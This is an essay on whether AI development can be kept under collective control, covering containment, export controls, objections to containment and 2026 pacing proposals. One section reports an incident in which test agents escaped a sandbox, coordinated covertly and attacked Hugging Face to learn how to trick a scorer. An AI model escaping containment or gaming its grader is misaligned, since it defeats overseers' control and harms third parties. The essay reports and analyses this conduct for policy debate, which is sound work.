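# Containing AI: whether its development can be kept under collective control

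## What containment means and who decides about AI now

Containment of artificial intelligence (AI) is a society's attempt to keep control over how fast AI develops and in what direction. A containment regime is the whole set of laws, agreements, institutions and technical checks used for this. No complete regime exists. A handful of companies, most of them American, decide when to build a more capable AI system, and governments have begun to step in mainly when a company wants to release one. Researchers, officials and the companies themselves disagree about whether a fuller regime could work and whether it would be good. Proposals range from leaving competition alone to an international ban on the most advanced systems.

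### Suleyman's idea of containment

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and now runs Microsoft's AI division, gave the term this sense in *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with the journalist Michael Bhaskar. *AI can be an extraordinary force for good* (Suleyman, 2023), an excerpt from the book, defines containment as a group of interlocking "technical, social, and legal mechanisms" that limit and direct a technology. He pictures guardrails at many levels, strong enough in theory to stop a runaway catastrophe. Regulation is only one of them. It does not prevent accidents, stop determined criminals or change states' reasons for wanting the technology. Every government wants both to lead in AI and to restrain it, but he writes that "advantage and control point in opposing directions".

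The word "containment" recalls the early Cold War, when the American diplomat George Kennan argued for containing the Soviet Union through hard power combined with economic and cultural pressure. Suleyman (2024), in *Containment for AI*, borrows the policy's breadth, its reliance on laws and treaties, and its long time horizon, but not the idea of an enemy. He wants a balance between people and their tools that keeps the technology safe and under society's control, with the ability "at the limit" to say no to it. The comparison also breaks down because Kennan's policy targeted a foreign power, whereas AI containment has to restrain the same companies and governments that would carry it out, a difference Suleyman does not dwell on.

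Engineers use "containment" in a much narrower sense, to mean running a single AI system inside a sealed test environment, or sandbox, so that it cannot reach the internet or other people's computers. Suleyman thinks a few things, such as rogue malware, do need to be sealed off. But even perfect sandboxes would not give a society any say over what goes into them.

He also lists questions for judging how hard a technology is to contain, and most of the answers suggest that AI is hard to contain. It has countless uses, it is more software than physical objects, it can act without supervision, and it offers a large military and economic advantage to whoever leads. One answer is more encouraging, because advanced AI needs specialised chips, and making them requires materials, machines and knowledge that few places have.

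The book ends with ten steps toward containment. Suleyman wants far more money for safety engineering, on the scale of the Apollo programme, and audits to confirm that safety measures work. He would buy time by slowing development, perhaps with export controls. Critics should help build the technology, and companies should tie profit to a wider purpose. Governments should build AI and set standards themselves, and then negotiate treaties. He also wants a culture of real commitment among researchers and popular movements for containment. The tenth step is to make the other nine reinforce one another.

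In *AI's Wave*, a 2024 review of the book in Issues in Science and Technology, Carl Mitcham and Lukas Fuchs call these proposals the book's "most provocative and problematic" part. Their main example is the comparison of an international safety programme to Apollo. Landing on the moon was a hard engineering problem with a clear finish, they argue, while a safety programme would be more like ending poverty, where people dispute what the problem is and no one can declare it solved. They also doubt that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous development everywhere. They are more favourable to the steps on government involvement and treaties, which they think legislators in Europe and the United States had begun to act on.

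In Axios' 2023 interview *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, Suleyman suggested that the thinking behind export controls on China could also limit who develops the most powerful AI in the US. That idea has looked less fanciful since June 2026, when the US government used export controls against an American AI company. The objection about detecting AI development worldwide still applies.

### Three tests for a regime

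A proposed regime has to pass three tests. First, restraint must be rational for those asked to practise it, so a company or state that holds back needs reason to expect that it will not simply lose its place to a rival. Second, useful progress must continue, because people would also lose by going without better medicine, education and energy. Third, the decisions must be collective, meaning that bodies answerable to the people affected either make them or can overrule them.

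A plan to contain AI can pass one test and fail another. If a single company promises to stop development, its competitors gain whatever it gives up, so the promise is hard to keep. A ban on all new models would ensure restraint but sacrifice progress. A pact among the leading companies might be rational for each of them and allow useful work to continue, but the people who profit from AI would still make the decisions.

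"Collective" control has three meanings that are easily confused. It can mean control by one state, whose government directs the companies on its territory. It can mean control by several states bound by an agreement, which deals with foreign rivals but may give their citizens no more say than before. Or it can mean control by the public, through legislatures, courts and open rules. Suleyman concedes in his book that the "we" who are supposed to contain technology do not yet exist as a body able to act, and he proposes to build one. Until such a body exists, a government's claim to act for everyone needs checking against the third meaning, because a secret decision by one head of state is collective only in the first sense.

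### What there is to control

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set the weights through training rather than by hand, using thousands of chips to adjust them repeatedly until the model performs well. Many models now run as agents, which operate a computer and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

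A frontier developer is a company or state project that trains the most capable models of its time. A model that counts as frontier this year may be ordinary next year. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) places OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead. Other American companies, such as Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft, also build frontier models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI.

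Training compute is the total amount of calculation used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Suleyman says the compute behind large models grew a billionfold in the decade to early 2024. Compute matters for containment because it requires chips and data centres, which an inspector can count, whereas a better training method can be sent by email.

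That advantage shrinks once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run or alter this open-weight model. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that the developer loses control of it. A company can switch off a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall copies on other people's machines.

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their more capable successors, and each generation speeds up the next. Many researchers expect it to be the quickest route to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would also leave less time to notice a mistake before the next generation arrives. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that its model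 Claude wrote more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how capable its models appear, though at the same time it called for a coordinated way to pause. Suleyman argues in Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* that every company and government would have to keep containing a self-improving system "in perpetuity".

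### Who decides in late 2026

A frontier model involves three decisions: whether to train it, whether to use it inside the company, and whether to release it. In the United States, the developer makes the first two largely on its own, under heavy pressure to move quickly. According to a Hoover Institution paper, only money and physics limit two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers. That is a fair description of training but no longer of release, because the American government has intervened in releases several times since June 2026.

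In an executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump told agencies to design a voluntary framework for models with advanced hacking abilities. Developers could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. A classified process sets the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models cross it. Trump expressly ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence.

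Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, after Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards against hacking. Kahn and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* that Anthropic had to disable the models for everyone, including its own staff, and that the government lifted the controls two weeks later, after the company had strengthened the safeguards. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It released the model widely on 9 July, after the administration agreed.

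The administration denies that it runs a licensing system. It finished its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October, Conner still could not establish which models the framework covers or who has seen it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Large companies have read the rules, while open-source developers were largely left out, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026).

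In his analysis for the Center for American Progress, a think tank opposed to the administration, Adam Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate but worries that there is no check on it. He argues that under secret rules, a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model before an election and refuse it to the other. He does not allege that this has happened, but the example shows how far control by one state can be from control by the public. Conner wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to disclosure and court review.

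Other laws also apply to frontier developers, including the European Union's AI Act and statutes in California and New York. But most existing rules do not cover what a company does with a model on its own premises, as the policy expert Peter Wallich told Kahn and Forlini. That gap became hard to ignore in July 2026.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. It ran them with fewer safeguards than its public products have, in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet. Some of the test problems may have had no solution. Agents working on those problems found a way onto the internet and turned an internal file service into a message board, where they shared discoveries and divided up work. Between 8 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for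 other developers.

METR and Redwood Research, two independent organisations that OpenAI asked to investigate, found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting answers obtained by cheating. They already had a way to produce the answers, and the findings corrected early press accounts that described the attack as an attempt to steal them. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because the scorer in use did not check how an agent had reached its answer, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

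The agents did limited damage. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also entered other outside accounts and parts of OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported no sign of tampering with the public models the company hosts. Hugging Face had informed the police but did not yet know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July and announced this the next day, although one of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May.

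The incident changed the debate partly because of how the public learned of it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, noted in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that no rule on frontier AI obliged either company to disclose anything. She argued that reviews before release miss the most advanced models, which companies use internally first, and proposed testing the best internal models at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. The incident also prompted responses within the industry. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", paused part of its training, and in late August was still holding back its largest planned run of that kind. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework able to slow development, arguing that no company could risk slowing down alone.

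The law professor Kate Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, blamed the break-in on an ordinary firm that had cut corners rather than on models too powerful to contain. She warned that awe at the models would lead legislators to the wrong remedies, and preferred compulsory incident reports, independent audits and liability for harm to third parties. OpenAI's own account gives her considerable support. The company already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many of its models, but did not run it on these tests. It later found that the monitoring system in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the agents also exploited previously unknown flaws in a sandbox that OpenAI had checked beforehand, so carelessness explains only part of what happened.

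Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, drew a lesson from the attack that weighs against tighter control. He told Kahn and Forlini that open models let defenders work "without asking anyone's permission". When his staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the work, because a request to study an attack looks much like a request to prepare one. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines.

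## The case against containment

People reject containment on three grounds. Some hold that restraint cannot last, because a technology arrives once its prerequisites exist. Others think that a democracy that slows down will lose the lead in AI to China. A third group accepts that AI can do serious harm but would build defences where people use it rather than restrict who may develop it. Answering one objection does not answer the others. Someone can think a ban on advanced AI is workable, for instance, and still oppose it because defenders would lose open tools like the one Hugging Face relied on in July.

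### Inevitability

Mechanize, an American start-up that says it aims to automate all work, makes the boldest version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written* (2025). Its founders hold that physical constraints and economic incentives have already fixed the future course of civilisation. They argue that a new technology tends to appear soon after the ones it depends on, and that several people often produce it independently, as British and German engineers did with the jet engine in the 1930s. Societies that had no contact also each developed farming, cities and writing. If inventions depended mainly on what people chose to pursue, the founders reason, such coincidences would be rare.

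On this view, a company that refuses to build some kind of AI changes only who builds it and when. Full automation will come because it is so valuable to whoever has it, and the only choice left is whether to speed it up or let others go first. Mechanize has a financial interest in this conclusion, since it makes its money by selling AI developers simulated workplaces for training their models, but the historical evidence it relies on still needs an answer.

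Suleyman wants containment to succeed, but he is almost as pessimistic about its history. According to *Technological Containtment*, P2P Foundation's summary of his book, people tried to hold back the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, a device that sped up weaving. The Tokugawa shogunate in seventeenth-century Japan and the Qianlong emperor in eighteenth-century China resisted foreign technology in general. None of these efforts worked "in the long run".

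Japan's shogunate cut off most foreign contact for more than two centuries, from the 1630s until American warships arrived in 1853. A regime meant to slow AI while safety research catches up would need to last for years, or perhaps decades, so the Japanese case is much stronger evidence against permanent containment than against delay. The policy failed because a better-armed country forced Japan to open, which is evidence for the argument about rivalry. The crossbow is a weaker example. A church council condemned its use against Christians in 1139 and armies went on using it, but the council had no inspectors and no way to cut off the supply.

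The evidence from simultaneous invention also has a gap, since it comes only from technologies that were built. Patent records leave out those that people could have built but chose not to. *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, an essay in Discover Magazine by an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, calls the inevitability argument misleading and traces it to an old belief in technological determinism. People who hold that belief tell sceptics that they can learn to use AI or be left behind, like the hand weavers who resisted mechanical looms.

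Valuable technologies that people chose not to pursue would be evidence against inevitability. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, collects examples in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project looks for cases in which someone could have expected to gain substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms to others. This definition excludes technologies that people dropped because they did not work or were unprofitable. Several well-known episodes seem to fit it.

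- **Vaccine trials by deliberate infection.** In 2020 some researchers proposed to test Covid-19 vaccines by infecting volunteers on purpose. Such a trial needs far fewer participants than an ordinary one and can finish much sooner, and the first company to market stood to earn billions. No developer did it. The first study to infect volunteers with the virus began in Britain in March 2021, when several vaccines were already in use.
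- **Solar geoengineering.** Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere would probably cool the planet, at a price many governments could afford. None has tried it at scale. Harvard scientists planned a small balloon flight over northern Sweden in 2021, but it never took place after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected, and Harvard ended the project in 2024.
- **Gene-edited babies.** The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first in 2018. Scientists around the world condemned him and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. No rush to copy him followed, although by 2025 a few start-ups were working towards editing embryos.

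These cases refute the claim that every valuable technology arrives as soon as it can. The last one also counts against the idea that refusing to build a technology only changes who builds it, because the others mostly continued to hold back after one man went ahead.

It is less clear how far these examples apply to AI. A vaccine company could not have profited from a deliberate-infection trial that regulators refused to accept, and nobody can charge customers for a cooler planet. Frontier AI developers already have paying customers, and armies and spy agencies want what they make. AI research also mostly lacks the ethics boards and licensing bodies that can stop a medical project before it starts. And some resistance is only national. American utilities all but stopped ordering nuclear reactors in the late 1970s, while France, South Korea and later China went on building them, much as Mechanize's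 founders would predict. Resistance to geoengineering may turn out only to have delayed it.

A weaker version of the inevitability argument therefore still holds. A technology that is very profitable, useful in war and easy to copy is hard to hold back, and if one country restrains it, development may only move elsewhere. AI already has the first two properties. Whether it is easy to copy depends a good deal on chips, which are still scarce and come from few suppliers.

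### Rivalry with China

The most public use of the rivalry argument came in September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked the industry to increase models' capabilities more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI said they supported this. President Trump responded the next day, telling reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

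Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that Trump also thought winning would itself help to deal with the risks. He conceded that the government could put up guardrails but named none, and he blamed the warnings on unidentified "negative forces" raising things that "won't happen". A day later he called the whole matter "a hoax" in a phone call that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took on stage at a conference. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," Trump said, according to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. On social media he wrote that the only safeguard the country needs is a strong and intelligent president, and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them.

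Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, made a more moderate version of the case. He wanted "some guardrails, some safety measures", but thought losing the American edge over China would itself threaten national security.

Trump's remarks combine two claims, that the dangers of AI are a hoax and that the United States must stay ahead of China. If the dangers are a hoax, there is no reason to slow down and China hardly matters. But if they are real, his case against slowing down depends entirely on the argument about China, and a lead in AI protects the United States only if the country can control what it has built. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic over these worries, described the work as building a mind "without understanding what it wants". A country that loses control of such a system gains nothing from having built it first. Trump's reasoning is much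 stronger for dangers that come from people, such as a hostile government with better cyberweapons.

David Sacks argued instead that Anthropic and OpenAI could slow down on their own. He was the White House's chief adviser on AI until March 2026 and still co-chairs its advisory council on science and technology. If their unreleased models frightened them, he wrote, he supported their decision to slow down, but they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He told them the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it". On this view, the leading companies set the pace, so they don't need to wait for Congress, let alone for a deal with China.

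Sacks objected to what the companies asked for in return. Amodei had proposed an exemption from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, so that developers could coordinate on safety. Sacks replied that the companies wanted the law suspended so they could "form a cartel", according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He suspected an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep newer rivals out. He also rejected any government approval process that would replace product liability, a maker's legal duty to pay for harm its product causes. He argued that fear of lawsuits already gave the companies a selfish reason to be careful.

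Sacks did not oppose all regulation. In a Bloomberg interview, reported by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026), he called standards for transparency and audits a good idea, provided the auditors were truly independent of the companies. He agreed with Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission and no ally of the administration, that developers of unsafe AI may face civil and even criminal cases. But he said of the growing alarm, "I think this is becoming a panic," in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026). When six companies signed a one-page accord at the White House on 29 September, he said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026).

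Sacks's position is hard to reconcile with the president's, because if any American slowdown helps China, a voluntary one helps it just as much as a compulsory one. The two men also accused the companies of opposite things, since Trump thought the proposed rules would ruin them and Sacks thought the rules would entrench them. Sacks told rival companies to agree not to build superintelligence, but he opposed the waiver that would let them make such an agreement without legal risk. It is unclear how large that risk is. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation before acting on safety, which concedes part of Sacks's point. But Sacks did not address the possibility that a company slowing down alone could still lose its customers and staff to a competitor in the same city.

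The rivalry argument works best against unilateral restraint, which few people calling for a slowdown defend. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) accepts that declining to build AI may place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". He wants democratic governments to coordinate with each other and then negotiate with China. His most relevant proposal is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He writes that going from extremely fast to somewhat fast "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" and could make the process much safer. He compares the limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles and left each side with its deterrent. Amodei too has an interest in the outcome, because Anthropic would gain from a slowdown that preserved its place near the front.

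Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact could work without trust. Wagman, a fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School, proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, since neither country has good reason to hold back unless it is fairly sure that its rival is bound too. On this view, rivals can agree to restraint if each has that assurance, but there are good reasons to doubt that anyone can provide it. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, that the coordination required was "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world.

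The administration's conduct suggests that it does not regard every arrangement with China as surrender. Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September, ten days after the "hoax" call. The two governments then agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. Analysts in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) saw a risk that both countries share, but also continuing competition between them. Although a dialogue binds neither country, agreeing to one would make little sense if the administration cared only about the race.

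Rivalry with China is also a poor argument against rules that barely slow anyone down. Compulsory incident reports and independent audits take some of a developer's time and money, but they would hardly eliminate the lead over China. Tighter security against the theft of model weights would help to keep that lead.

### Resilience

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the third argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so because organisations, laws and habits adapt slowly. They expect people to remain in control of AI during a similarly slow transition, and they consider a sudden leap to uncontrollable superintelligence speculative.

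Narayanan and Kapoor therefore see a choice between two policies. Nonproliferation means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, through licences to build it, export controls or bans on open-weight models. Resilience means preparing in advance to reduce the harm when something goes wrong. They think governments have to pick one as their main approach, because nonproliferation makes a society less resilient.

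The first objection to nonproliferation is practical. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and better methods and cheaper hardware keep lowering the cost of reaching any given level of capability. Criminals can ignore licensing requirements. Inspectors can monitor a few giant data centres, but as training gets cheaper, they would need increasingly intrusive powers to monitor a growing number of ordinary ones.

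Opponents of containment also think that partial success would be dangerous. With fewer developers, those that remained would hold more power, and more of the world's software would depend on the same few models. A flaw in one model could then affect all the software that depended on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s spread through the many machines running Microsoft Windows. A society that had relied on keeping AI scarce would also be poorly prepared when somebody leaked or stole a model's weights.

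Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate their alternative to containment with phishing, the use of fraudulent emails to obtain passwords. A model cannot reliably distinguish a marketing department's request for a persuasive email from a thief's, because the malice lies in how the person uses the text. Spam filters, browsers and login systems have more information about that use, so the main defences belong there. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor favour incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government and help for defenders who want to use AI. They also count open models as an aid to resilience.

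On 24 July 2026 Nvidia and other large technology companies urged American policymakers not to ban open models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model, so it would lose customers under a ban. But the companies also had a decent example of how open models can be useful. Days earlier, Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on its systems, which its staff used an open-weight model to study.

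Suleyman takes nearly the opposite view in his book. He thinks some measure of anti-proliferation is necessary. He admits that it may mean real censorship across borders, and he is not always sure where the balance lies, but he believes that "complete openness will push humanity off the narrow path".

Much of this disagreement is about which harms people can repair afterwards. After a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, a company can rebuild its servers, replace its passwords and fix the flaw that let the intruders in, which leaves it better defended against the next attack. People can recover from most fraud and much cybercrime in the same way, so the case for resilience looks convincing for these harms.

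An engineered disease is different because engineers cannot fix a human body with an overnight update, as they can a server. Early detection, stocks of protective equipment and faster vaccines would save many lives, and they are worth having whatever happens with AI because they would also help against natural outbreaks. But they do nothing for people who die before the response begins. Sacks's remedy, a lawsuit, also comes after the harm, and a company can pay out no more than it owns.

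Some failures would damage the means of repair. An AI system that copied itself widely and resisted shutdown would keep acting while people tried to respond. A group that used AI to seize a government could dismantle the courts and newspapers that might have corrected it. Releasing a model's weights is a lesser example, because nobody can recall them, though the release does no harm by itself. A society's defences against such outcomes need to work the first time.

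Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nonproliferation offers no guarantee either. If a ban fails once, a society that had prepared nothing else faces the same catastrophe with fewer defences. That is a good reason to build resilience under any regime, but a weak reason to leave the most dangerous development unrestricted, since a restriction that eventually fails may still have given society years to prepare.

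Their argument also relies on AI being adopted slowly, and that premise has weakened since 2025. Hospitals and banks may take decades to reorganise around AI, but an AI company can use a new model on its own code the day training ends. The July attack began inside a developer's test environment, before any customer could adopt anything. In September Amodei warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to direct swarms of agents capable of taking over the internet. He was arguing for a slowdown, but if his forecast is even roughly right, defenders have far less time than Narayanan and Kapoor assumed.

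Amodei says he favors pacing because prevention needs time to keep up with capabilities. Such a slowdown is compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, because it does not itself restrict who may build AI and it gives everyone else more time to harden their systems. Their objections apply much more strongly to plans that would permanently keep advanced AI in a few hands.

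## Pacing by the companies, with outside checks

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it. Most of its prominent advocates run or work for the companies that build frontier models. They want to keep building while outside observers monitor the work from inside the company, and they want governments to hold their competitors to the same pace. Anthropic and its chief executive published the most detailed version of this proposal in three documents between June and November 2026.

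### From a promise to a conditional pledge

The idea predates this year's alarm. In 2023 *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a five-step scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses certain work, and the other developers are told and pause related work too. They study the danger, put precautions in place and only then resume. Because the other developers also pause, a company can admit a problem in its own model without giving its rivals an advantage.

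In 2023 Anthropic set limits for itself and promised to halt work that might be dangerous. *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) reports that the company loosened this promise in February 2026, saying it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company said it did this because policy had shifted from safety towards competitiveness and economic growth. Even if that is a fair description of Washington, a promise to stop is most needed when a rival is close behind, because that is when a company has the most to lose by stopping.

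Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and company co-founder Jack Clark, appeared in June. Much of it is evidence that AI is taking over AI research. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI system. Its best model achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and a newer one achieved about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. In another experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

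Favaro and Clark conclude that AI development will probably become largely automated, with people still choosing the direction, and they worry about what would happen if people stopped choosing it. They write that Anthropic expects it would slow its work, or stop for a time, if the other leading developers did the same and could prove it. For that to happen, several well-funded developers in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would need a way to confirm that the others had stopped. Somebody would also have to decide what starts a pause, what ends it and who judges disputes.

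No such arrangement existed, so the pledge required nothing of Anthropic in June. Favaro and Clark wrote that one company could pause immediately on its own, but that this would mostly change which company was ahead.

In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. Its key sentence, which Reece (2026) quoted on his blog, is that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. The signatories wanted the means to slow down, but left open whether or when anyone should use them. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists among them Dario Amodei and his fellow Anthropic founders Clark, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann, along with OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain. Anthropic also endorsed the petition as a company.

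By early September some of them wanted more than the option to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting AI systems to behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace until shared safety bars are established". In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) took his words as a sign that the industry was coming to agree.

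### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* followed on 12 September. Puel (2026) points out in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* that in January Amodei had still regarded a slowdown as basically impossible, because he thought autocracies would carry on whatever democracies did. He changed his mind because AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He added that similar but less serious incidents had happened at other companies, including his own.

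Amodei also says he did not support the 2023 calls for a pause because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so researchers had little to study. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies spend the time on alignment.

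His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help, because competition law stands in the way.
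3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei distinguishes four levels of agreement for the third step. The least demanding is a ban on narrow, dangerous uses of AI, and the most demanding is a full pause. The speed limit on recursive self-improvement lies between them.

Amodei's rivals replied within days. Musk posted "Dario is right", and Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was considering slower development, according to Gibson (2026), in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. DoNews' *AI是《九阴真经》，但Dario Amodei不是王重阳*, a Chinese column on the episode, reports that Altman also agreed in public that the industry needed to pace frontier development, and said he would postpone OpenAI's stock market listing if safety required it. Hassabis joined them "more cautiously",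 in the words of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who regards the whole proposal as dubious in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (2026).

The essay committed only Anthropic, and only to the first step, which was to let people watch its work. Anthropic had also made its 2023 pledge alone, and that pledge went much further because it promised to stop work. Puel overlooks it in calling the essay's commitment the first time an AI company had promised to act alone, though modestly.

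### What an embedded evaluator can do

Outside testers usually receive a finished model shortly before its release. They can test how it behaves, but they learn little about how the company trained it, what it did in internal use or which warnings the staff ignored. An embedded evaluator works inside the company for months and sees the training process as well as the result. Amodei says such evaluators should check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and the methods that produce them. He names METR, which had already helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, as a suitable candidate.

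That attack suggests what outside evaluators might catch. One OpenAI team had seen warning signs about six weeks before the break-in. An evaluator with access to the same records could have raised the alarm outside the team, and perhaps outside the company. But the evaluator would still have had to look at the right records, and OpenAI's own staff, who had better access than any visitor, did not understand what the signs meant.

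The evaluator also makes other promises more credible. If Anthropic says it has delayed a training run, outsiders have to take its word for it unless someone can see what the company's chips are doing. Amodei treats this step as the foundation for the other two because companies that agree on a speed limit will each want evidence that their competitors are keeping to it.

An embedded evaluator cannot stop anything, and the company that invited it in can ask it to leave. Amodei compares the role to that of bank supervisors. American regulators assign teams of examiners to the largest banks all year round, often with desks in the building. Those examiners can demand documents by law, and their agencies can order a bank to end a risky practice, fine it or remove its managers. David Karpf, who studies the politics of technology, objects in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that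 bankers listen to supervisors because the government can punish the bank, and that METR has no such power behind it.

The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023 suggests that even legal power is not enough to make outside checks work. Federal Reserve supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed. They had the authority to act on them but moved too slowly. An AI evaluator would have less authority and would oversee an industry that changes faster.

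Karpf's objection fits the voluntary arrangement that Anthropic adopted in September better than it fits the full proposal. From the start, Amodei wanted governments to make evaluators compulsory, and by November he also wanted them to have the power to block a model. Until a legislature acts, evaluators depend on publicity for influence. METR's staff have already reported from inside Anthropic that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Such a finding can embarrass a company that has called for a slowdown, but does not oblige it to change anything.

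### Why a slowdown may need antitrust relief

American antitrust law treats an agreement between competitors to limit what they produce much like an agreement to fix prices, because both harm customers. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed not to train a model above a certain size before 2028, they would together be keeping better products off the market. Prosecutors could take them to court, and customers who lost money could sue for three times their losses.

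Good intentions might not protect the companies from antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers who had agreed not to bid against one another on price. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and unsafe buildings. The court replied, in effect, that competitors may not decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous. The Justice Department has also sued companies for jointly delaying a technology. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to hold back pollution controls, and they settled.

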